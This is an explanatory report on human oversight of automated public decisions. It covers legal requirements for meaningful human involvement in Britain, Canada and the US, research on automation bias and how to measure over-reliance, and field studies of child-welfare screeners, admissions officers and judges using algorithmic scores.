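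Britain used to have the same Article 22 as the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced it with provisions that came into force on 5 February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, so a rubber stamp is not enough in Britain either. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This is consistent with SCHUFA, which does not bind British courts. The Act does not specify what a reviewer must know or how much time they need, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

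The larger change concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An EU agency generally needs a specific law before it can make such a decision about a claimant. A British agency may now do so without a specific law, unless it uses sensitive data, as long as it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Human review then depends on the claimant challenging the decision, so people who do not understand the letter or are too ill to reply may never reach a reviewer. Robodebt's online process had the same flaw.

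Canada's directive binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on the system's decisions. Before using a system, the department completes an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels based on how serious and lasting its effects may be. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. A tool that ends someone's disability benefit would probably be at level III or higher. The directive also requires departments to train staff to review, explain and oversee the system. Its weak point is that an official can formally make the "final decision" by approving whatever the system recommends. The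 training requirement makes this less likely but does not check whether it happens.

The US memorandum, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies, avoids this threshold problem better than the others. It classifies AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators and suitable human oversight. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, and the memorandum requires timely human review and a chance to appeal only "when appropriate". A person wrongly flagged for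 fraud therefore has a less certain claim to human review than under the British rules.

The memorandum does not bind state governments, so a system like Michigan's MiDAS would fall outside it. Spatola reports that states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building their own frameworks, with tools such as inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and duties of human review. He worries that many current policy discussions address whether a person can technically intervene before a final decision, but leave open whether that person is in a position to scrutinise anything. Amsterdam's appeal court asked Uber that second question, and the company could not answer it for three of the four drivers in the case.

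## What automation bias is and how it is measured

An official may have the information, time and authority to disagree with a system, know that it makes mistakes, and still follow it when the file shows that the system is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research, described it in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the output as a shortcut instead of looking at the evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) say that people show the bias when they rely on a system more than its reliability justifies.

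### Errors of commission and omission

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it.

Suppose a tool flags a benefits claimant for undeclared income, but the file contains a letter from the employer saying the money was back pay. An official who stops the payment anyway makes an error of commission. The next claim has no flag, although the tenancy agreement in the file expired a year ago. An official who would normally have noticed the date, but approves the claim because no warning appeared, makes an error of omission. Errors of omission like this can happen only where officials also handle unflagged claims.

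### Other reasons for following or rejecting a system

An official can accept a wrong output without showing automation bias. Alberdi et al. (2009) object even to the term "over-reliance", because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and the usual responses, more training or new procedures, do not address all of them.

Automation complacency means that people monitor a system less because they expect it to work. For example, a supervisor is supposed to examine 50 automated benefit renewals every night, but after a year without problems she opens only five and misses a fault in the data. She never looked at the other evidence, so she did not trust the system over it. Complacency often leads to errors of omission, so in practice it overlaps with automation bias.

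Selective adherence, a term from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes or prior beliefs. An official might accept a high fraud score for a claimant with a foreign surname, but call a claimant with a familiar surname and the same score to ask for an explanation. This official does not overtrust the tool in general, and an average over all cases could look normal.

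The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is giving a system's advice too little weight. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The crew were under extreme stress, so distrust of the computer was probably only part of the reason.

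Trust in a good tool can also be reasonable. If an official has compared a tool's totals with hundreds of payslips and never found a mistake, it makes sense to stop adding them up by hand. That decision was still sound even if the tool later gets a total wrong and the official misses it. It would be unreasonable to stop checking a fraud score that is wrong in three flags out of four.

Finally, officials may defer to a system because of targets or fear of blame. Suppose an official reads the employer's letter and concludes that the claimant is honest, but stops the payment anyway because releasing it needs a manager's signature and she is behind on her daily target. She may also worry that if the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, there will be a record that she ignored a warning. Kahn and her co-authors cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action,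 and leaving a flag in place can feel like inaction. Spatola describes reliance under this kind of pressure as "socially and cognitively rational". Changing this official's target might help, but a course on cognitive bias would not, because the tool has not misled her.

Real accidents often have several of these causes. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed and three people died. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. An operator who followed that practice may have trusted the machine too much, done what the organisation expected, or both.

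### The 1999 flight experiment

The best-known early experiment appeared in 1999 in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details.

Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events. For half the students, an automated aid announced the events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong or miss an event, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The students could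 check the aid just by looking at another part of the screen.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of them on average (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average (65 per cent), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

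The evidence on omission errors is stronger because the students who worked without the aid show how many events people would have missed without it. There is no such comparison for commission errors, because those students received no instructions they could wrongly follow.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The benefit when the aid was right outweighed the errors it caused. That is a good reason to keep the aid in an exercise with gauges, but a benefits office could see the same overall improvement and still have a serious problem, because each error of commission may stop an honest person's income.

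The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent on average, below its actual rate of about 94 per cent, yet they still followed it when it was visibly wrong. This raises a problem for the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, because knowing that the aid was fallible did not lead these students to check it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors.

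The participants were undergraduates pressing buttons for course credit, and their mistakes harmed no one, so their situation was very different from that of officials judging a person's file. But the experiment shows that the bias can appear in people who have no targets to meet and no manager to fear, even when the correct information is on the same screen.

### Attention

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people distribute their attention. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention. People then shift their attention from the task the system seems to be handling to the tasks that need them. In the flight experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, while the aid appeared to be monitoring the gauges.

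Reduced checking can reinforce itself. Because the system is usually right, someone who checks less usually suffers no consequences and so feels justified in checking even less. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them.

People can also look at the evidence without taking it in. In some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, participants called up all the readings they needed to see that a system's diagnosis was wrong but still accepted it. An agency's logs might therefore show that an official opened the employer's letter, but not that the official weighed it against the score.

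### Why people come to rely too much

One cause of automation bias is the effort it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes to AI were also less likely to correct them.

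Better systems make checking seem less worthwhile. If checking an output takes 20 minutes and one output in five is wrong, an official finds an error for every 100 minutes of work. If one in 100 is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours on average. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. People using a very good system can then get worse results than people using a weaker one that keeps them alert. Some reduction in checking is reasonable as a system improves, but it becomes harmful when it exceeds what the improvement justifies.

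People may also treat a system as an authority. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a study in which people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Those who generally trusted technology more were more likely to accept its faulty suggestions, while those who enjoyed thinking hard about problems rejected more of them. Human advisers can have this authority too. In Spatola's experiments, advice from human experts influenced decisions more than advice from algorithms did. Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an adviser, human or AI, as highly competent made a difference. An agency that introduces a tool to its staff as "expert" may therefore make automation bias worse.

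Workload limits how much people can check. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states that proper review is possible only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly and *C* is the reviewers' available time. An office that cannot meet this condition must skip some outputs or review everything less thoroughly. Naito cites research on patent examiners who, after promotions that reduced their time per application, searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. These examiners were not following an AI system, so their leniency was due to workload, not automation bias. An official who is short of time may approve a wrong score for the same reason.

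Experiments suggest that time pressure makes decisions worse but does not always make people follow a system more often. In one of the puzzle experiments, with 485 participants, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle generally reduced accuracy, while reliance on the assistant remained strong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. They replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, however, their final estimates seemed to be further from the true percentage.

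People can also learn to stop looking for errors after a long run of correct outputs. Spatola reports that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think through the problem. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and her colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

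People can unlearn some of this reliance. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through a task of choosing moves. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted. An official might take much longer to adapt, because claimants who are wrongly refused may not appeal, and the official then never learns that the AI's flag was wrong.

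### Experience with AI

If people over-rely on AI because they do not understand it, more experience with it should reduce over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft in an imagined military setting. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer, so the researchers could see how the advice affected each decision.

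People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little experience and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who has used a chatbot for a month may have seen it do impressive things but not yet noticed a serious mistake.

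If the same holds for officials, a short introductory course could make some of them more confident in a tool without teaching them to find its errors. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign people to gain experience, so those who knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways, such as education. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing that a particular fraud tool handles irregular incomes badly.

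Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The researchers had thought cadets might be more prone to the bias, for example because the military values speed. They suggest that military education and the academy's teaching on AI may explain the result, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets took the test in May 2025, at least two years after the public did, and people had become much more familiar with AI in between.

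### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An agency needs two rates to tell whether its officials are catching an AI system's errors. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that a reviewer rejects. The agency can't tell this from its agreement rate, which is the share of all outputs that officials accept. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on decisions in tutoring, also distinguishes over-reliance from under-reliance, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on writing with AI, measures the two separately.

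Suppose a tool produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. One reviewer accepts the 90 right outputs and rejects the 10 wrong ones. A second reviewer accepts all 10 wrong outputs and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the other 10 right ones. Both reviewers agree with the tool 90 times out of 100, although the first made no mistakes and the second made 20.

Overall accuracy can be just as uninformative, because it can hide effects that cancel out. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an AI assistant for people checking facts, using items on which the AI's confidence was low. The versions that helped people most when the assistant was right also harmed them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve.

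### An example with 10,000 claims

A benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its tool flags 160 of the fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. It therefore classifies 94.7 per cent of all claims correctly, but about three in four of its 650 flags are wrong.

The office wrongly accuses 441 people if its reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the false flags, and 147 if the reviewer accepts 30 per cent. The tool is the same in both cases, so the difference of 294 people is due entirely to the reviewer. The table assumes that both reviewers accept all 160 correct flags. It also includes a third reviewer, who accepts and rejects flags almost at random.

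| Reviewer | Honest people accused | Fraudulent claims stopped | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Agreement with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts most false flags | 441 | 160 | 90% | 0% | 92% |
| Rejects most false flags | 147 | 160 | 30% | 0% | 47% |
| Decides almost at random | 231 | 76 | 47% | 52.5% | 47% |

The careful reviewer and the random one both accept 307 flags, so both have an agreement rate of 47 per cent. But the random reviewer accuses 84 more honest people and lets 84 more fraudulent claims through. A manager who saw only the agreement rate might praise both for their independence, or tell both to trust the tool more.

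The two reviewers' figures are even closer if the office counts every unflagged claim as agreement with the tool. The reviewer who accepts most false flags then agrees with the tool in 99.5 per cent of all 10,000 claims, and the careful one in 96.6 per cent. That difference of about three percentage points represents 294 wrongly accused people.

Even the careful reviewer, who catches 70 per cent of the tool's 490 false flags, still does a great deal of harm. The tool produces so many false flags that 147 of the 307 people this reviewer accuses, nearly half, are honest. For nine in ten accusations to be correct, the reviewer would have to accept every correct flag and no more than 17 of the false ones, or about 3.5 per cent.

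The table also leaves out the 40 fraudulent claims that the tool did not flag. They are among 9,350 unflagged claims, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two of them. An office therefore has to investigate a large sample, or insert test cases with known answers, to find out whether its officials miss fraud when no warning appears.

To calculate over-reliance, the office must also know which claims were wrongly flagged. It cannot use the reviewer's own decisions to determine this, because every flag the reviewer accepted would then count as correct, and over-reliance would always be zero.

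### What people would have decided alone

Some people who follow a system's wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it, so a high rate of over-reliance does not prove automation bias. Researchers also need to know what people decide alone. The 1999 experiment used a separate group that worked without the system, while more recent studies often ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice.

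*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* makes such a comparison for misleading AI advice in two fields. In an art task, non-experts were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 34 per cent of the time with misleading advice. In a task for dermatology professionals, accuracy fell from 51 to 44 per cent. The non-experts were wrong 66 per cent of the time with misleading advice, but they were already wrong 49 per cent of the time without it, so only the difference of 17 percentage points reflects the effect of the AI.

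The researchers also measured how often people changed their minds. Non-experts who had started with the right answer kept it about 67 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted them, and dermatology professionals about 85 per cent. When people had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, non-experts accepted the correction 31 per cent of the time and dermatology professionals 10 per cent. The professionals therefore changed their answers less often whether the AI was right or wrong, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison of the two groups.

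The measured rate of automation bias also depends on the denominator. The 7 per cent in *Stuck on Suggestions* is 38 changes from a correct judgement to a wrong one, out of 560 assessments. That total includes cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so following the advice could not have caused such a change. The rate must have been higher among the remaining cases. The experts also changed 29 wrong judgements to right ones, so changes made after seeing the advice were harmful more often than helpful.

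In the art task, participants who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 questions where the AI was right. Some of their resistance apparently came from a general reluctance to take advice, which protects people from a bad system but also keeps them from benefiting from a good one. If an agency tested its officials only with wrong outputs, an official who rejected every output would get the top score.

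## What studies of officials and other professionals found

Much of the research on automation bias tested students or members of the public as they watched gauges or solved puzzles. Officials make decisions about people, know the rules they apply and usually have a file in front of them. This might make them defer to a system less, but they might also have more reasons to defer. Researchers have tested this with invented and real cases, and the results conflict.

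### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three online experiments in the Netherlands, all with the same task. Participants imagined they sat on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants had, and told both groups it was 95 per cent accurate.

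The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. One of the three teachers had the lowest score, a 4, but another had the worst evaluation. A participant who dismissed the teacher with the 4 therefore followed the score rather than the evaluation.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
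| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens were a reasonable choice for this task because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. The civil servants worked for ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

Among citizens, the differences between the algorithm and the consultants were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, but they tested for it narrowly, by checking whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow a human expert who gives the same advice. An official who defers equally to both would show no bias on this measure and could still accept many wrong scores.

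In practice, few participants deferred to either. About nine in ten decided against the score in every group, which shows that people do not automatically follow a number when a written account contradicts it. Because the task had no right answer, the experiments do not show that participants caught an error or made better decisions. Some may have given the score too little weight, since anyone who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy had good reason to take the 4 seriously.

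### A Moroccan surname

The March 2020 experiment also tested selective adherence by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the participants saw the name El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and the others saw a typically Dutch surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score when it counted against El Amrani, and 8.6 per cent when it counted against the teacher with the Dutch name.

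This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042), which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, *p* is 0.083. Most of the difference came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score, of whom 12.9 per cent followed it against El Amrani and 6.2 per cent against the other teacher. Among those who thought that an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make discrimination worse. The results do not support this, although the sample was too small to compare the two gaps reliably.

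The civil servants did the opposite. Among those of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent followed the score against El Amrani and 8.3 per cent followed it against the teacher with the Dutch name. They took the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. A third of them mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

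Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the most likely explanation, because it made civil servants more alert to ethnic discrimination and more wary of algorithms. They have some evidence for the greater wariness. The 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm's score about as often as the consultants' (6.9 and 8.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that professional training explains the result, since other researchers have found discrimination among highly trained officials.

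The civil servants may also have given the answer they thought looked best. The invitation came from a panel linked to the government, and treating El Amrani well in a survey had no consequences for them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this explanation plausible but less likely. They cannot tell from their data whether it is right, because no civil servants took the test before the scandal. The sample was also unusual, with an average age of 55 and fewer than 30% women.

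More generally, survey vignettes (short invented cases like this one) differ from officials' daily work. Each participant made one decision, with both pieces of evidence side by side in a table. An official with a queue of files has to look for the contradicting evidence, and may have seen the tool get things right for months. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that researchers found more automation bias in aviation and healthcare because people there were used to reliable systems, and they warn that officials could become more deferential with experience. Their experiments show what people do once they have seen a conflict between a score and other evidence, but many failures of oversight happen earlier, when the official never finds the conflict.

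### Monitors who leave the worst recommendations alone

Sele and Chugunova found that people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

The monitors Sele and Chugunova describe change fewer of the badly wrong recommendations than they would if they chose which ones to change at random. If 10 of 100 recommendations are badly wrong and a monitor changes 10 at random, she will change one of the bad ones on average. One possible reason the monitors do worse is that they often cannot recognise a large error, since someone who could tell that a prediction was far off might not have needed it.

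Clerks at public job centres in Poland could change the profile that a system gave each unemployed person, but rarely did. They may well have been deferring to the system, particularly if they were short of time, but they may also have had few wrong profiles to correct.

Green (2022) concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies require. The review predates two large field experiments, one in child protection and one in university admissions, in which professionals used algorithmic scores to make real decisions.

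### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when a real system gives them wrong scores. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be reported again or removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

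For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the information the tool used. Workers therefore saw scores that were too low or too high, though most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers saw and did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

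The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports that a correctly working tool would have labelled mandatory.

The workers did not follow the tool blindly either. They investigated 66 per cent of all the reports it labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. In measures of reliance, this still counts as accepting more than half of the wrong labels. However, some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons unrelated to the score, since workers investigated nearly half of all reports anyway.

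The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They noticeably corrected for scores that were too high only at the top of the scale.

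The outcomes after the visits suggest that these were good decisions. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15 per cent of the others. These outcomes are not fully independent evidence, because the social workers who opened the cases belonged to the same system and may have relied on the same family history.

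De-Arteaga and colleagues also define an error as a departure from the score that the tool should have shown. They can therefore show that workers' decisions were closer to the correct score than to the faulty one, but they cannot show that workers noticed when the model itself was wrong about a child. The workers may not even have suspected a fault, since someone who read the records and ignored the displayed score would have produced much the same pattern.

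The fault was also unusually easy to overcome, because the workers could listen to the caller's account and open the county's records, which still held the correct information. Errors in the records themselves would have misled the workers as well as the tool. De-Arteaga and her co-authors add that these workers had learned to read such records before the tool existed, and ask whether people who start the job with a score on the screen would do as well. They cannot tell from their data, which end in December 2017, 16 months after the tool arrived.

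The tool did not explain its scores or show the data behind them. De-Arteaga and her colleagues note that showing the data could have helped workers find the fault, but could also have led them to trust the tool's summary and stop opening the original records.

Lee and colleagues describe a study of the same county in which Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' judgement reduced racial disparities. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9 per cent.

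### A randomised trial in child protection

A trial in a large Colorado county provides the strongest evidence that professionals can use a score well. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 children to two groups between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams who decided which families to investigate could see an algorithm's score for one group but not the other. Children who were reported again during the trial stayed in the same group.

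The teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings. One member read out the report, others looked up the family's history, and one of them, usually the supervisor, then checked the score. It ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The tool mainly used past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The teams did not have to consult it, but they recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

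Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records for the whole state, which the tool's developers had not used. Admissions involving an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six types before the trial but had not specified how to combine them. They report that other ways of combining them give similar results, the weakest with *p* = 0.100.

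When teams had the score, the share of children who ended up in the worst 1 per cent of the harm index fell by about 60 per cent. This was the clearest effect, but Grimon and Mills had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation. They detected no change in how often children were reported again or went into foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in foster care.

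A manager who measured how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool had made no difference. With the tool, teams did not investigate more families or more of the children with high scores. But the children they chose not to investigate later came to less harm than those in the group without scores, which means the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without the tool.

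The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When teams had a score, they wrote more about who lived in the household and had custody, and about what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the family's history, which freed the team to consider the current allegation in light of it. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or the discussion took at least 15 minutes. The researchers cannot rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, would have reminded the team to think about the family's history.

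The trial compares people with a tool to people without one, so it measures how much the tool helps its users. It does not measure how well they oversee it, because nobody gave the teams wrong scores to see whether they would notice.

To measure what the people contributed, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They could not test this on real families because the law requires some investigations whatever the score, for example when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history. Where the algorithm would have ignored a family that the workers visited, they assumed that the child would have come to no more harm without the visit. Although this assumption favours the algorithm, the algorithm alone did slightly worse than the teams with the tool under realistic assumptions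 about how much a visit helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence on harm to children therefore suggests that automation would probably not have done better. This is a more cautious conclusion than the one they claim in their abstract, that people and algorithm together would outperform automation.

The evidence on unequal treatment is stronger. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did without it. Without the tool, however, workers investigated Black children with below-average scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. This gap largely disappeared when workers could see the score. The finding is encouraging but rests on few children, since only 170 of the 4,681 were Black and some of the groups compared had little more than 20 members.

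### Admissions officers shown one of two scores

At a selective American university, Lee and colleagues tested whether an applicant's chances depend on which model the university uses. They trained two models on slightly different past data, and both predicted admission about equally well. More than 70 per cent of applicants ranked in a different tenth under one model than under the other. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, the admissions officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

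Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when admissions officers saw the more favourable score, even when the models disagreed widely. This protected applicants from an arbitrary technical choice. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, and the university used no cut-off score.

But the same result would have appeared if the officers had ignored the score. Lee and her colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the decisions were correct, because admissions have no agreed right answer. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against blind deference, but it does not show that the officers could tell a good score from a bad one.

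### Judges and risk scores

In 2011, Kentucky made judges use risk assessments when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Stevenson compared court records from before and after the change. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, she found that judges released more people at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

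Albright studied the same reform, which introduced a recommended default decision based on the risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that she found two causes of the wider racial gap after the reform. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the tool more often, so white defendants benefited more from its recommendations to release. This difference between counties could widen the gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants, which looks like selective adherence.

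A judge may have known something about a defendant that court records don't contain, so the records leave some doubt about individual overrides. Experiments can remove that doubt by giving everyone the same information. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that Green and Chen did this with members of the public and found a similar pattern. Participants followed the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one.

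Judges in Virginia also used their discretion systematically. Stevenson and Doleac, whose study Lee and colleagues summarise, found that higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants, even those with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers had expected. Whether the leniency was a mistake depends on the purpose of the sentence. A young person may be more likely to reoffend but also less to blame, and a tool that predicts reoffending does not account for blame.

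In a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, giving a judge a pretrial risk assessment made little overall difference to decisions or to defendants' later behaviour. The trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. If a judge releases a defendant whom the tool rated dangerous, the court eventually learns whether the defendant returned for trial or committed another offence, but if a judge detains someone whom the tool rated safe, nobody learns what that person would have done. Overrides towards detention therefore cannot be proved wrong in individual cases, and researchers have to estimate what the detained defendants would have done from the outcomes of similar defendants whom other judges released.

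Grimon and Mills cite work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang twice, once for the concern that people make questionable overrides and once among studies in which experts partly correct an algorithm's biases. Both can be true of the same court, because a few judges may improve on the tool's results when they override it while many others make them worse. An average over all judges could hide that difference.

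### What the studies compared

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each study could detect.

| Study | Who decided | What the researchers compared | Did they know which outputs were wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Citizens and civil servants, on an invented case | The same score from an algorithm or from consultants | No, the case had no right answer |
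| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline workers | Faulty and correct scores | Partly, they knew what the tool should have shown |
| Grimon and Mills | Child-protection teams | Decisions with and without a score | No, but they measured later harm to children |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Scores from two equally accurate models | No, admissions have no agreed right answer |

Of these four, only the Allegheny study can estimate how often professionals accepted wrong outputs. The others show that professionals did not simply obey a score, which is a weaker finding.

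### What the person knows that the tool doesn't

The professionals who did well had evidence the tool lacked. The Colorado teams knew the current allegation, and the Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information out of the algorithm may even have helped, because it reminded workers that their own part of the job mattered.

The kind of question the AI answers also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the truth, from predictions about what someone will do. An official can check a payslip to see whether a claimant had undeclared income, but a judge can't check whether a defendant will miss a future hearing. A judge who overrides a prediction therefore usually replaces one uncertain estimate with another.

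By this reasoning, an official who checks a fraud flag should be in a better position than a judge. But De-Arteaga and her co-authors also note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as those pilots and doctors do, and algorithm aversion mostly in prediction tasks. The official may therefore be less inclined to look for an error, even when able to find it.

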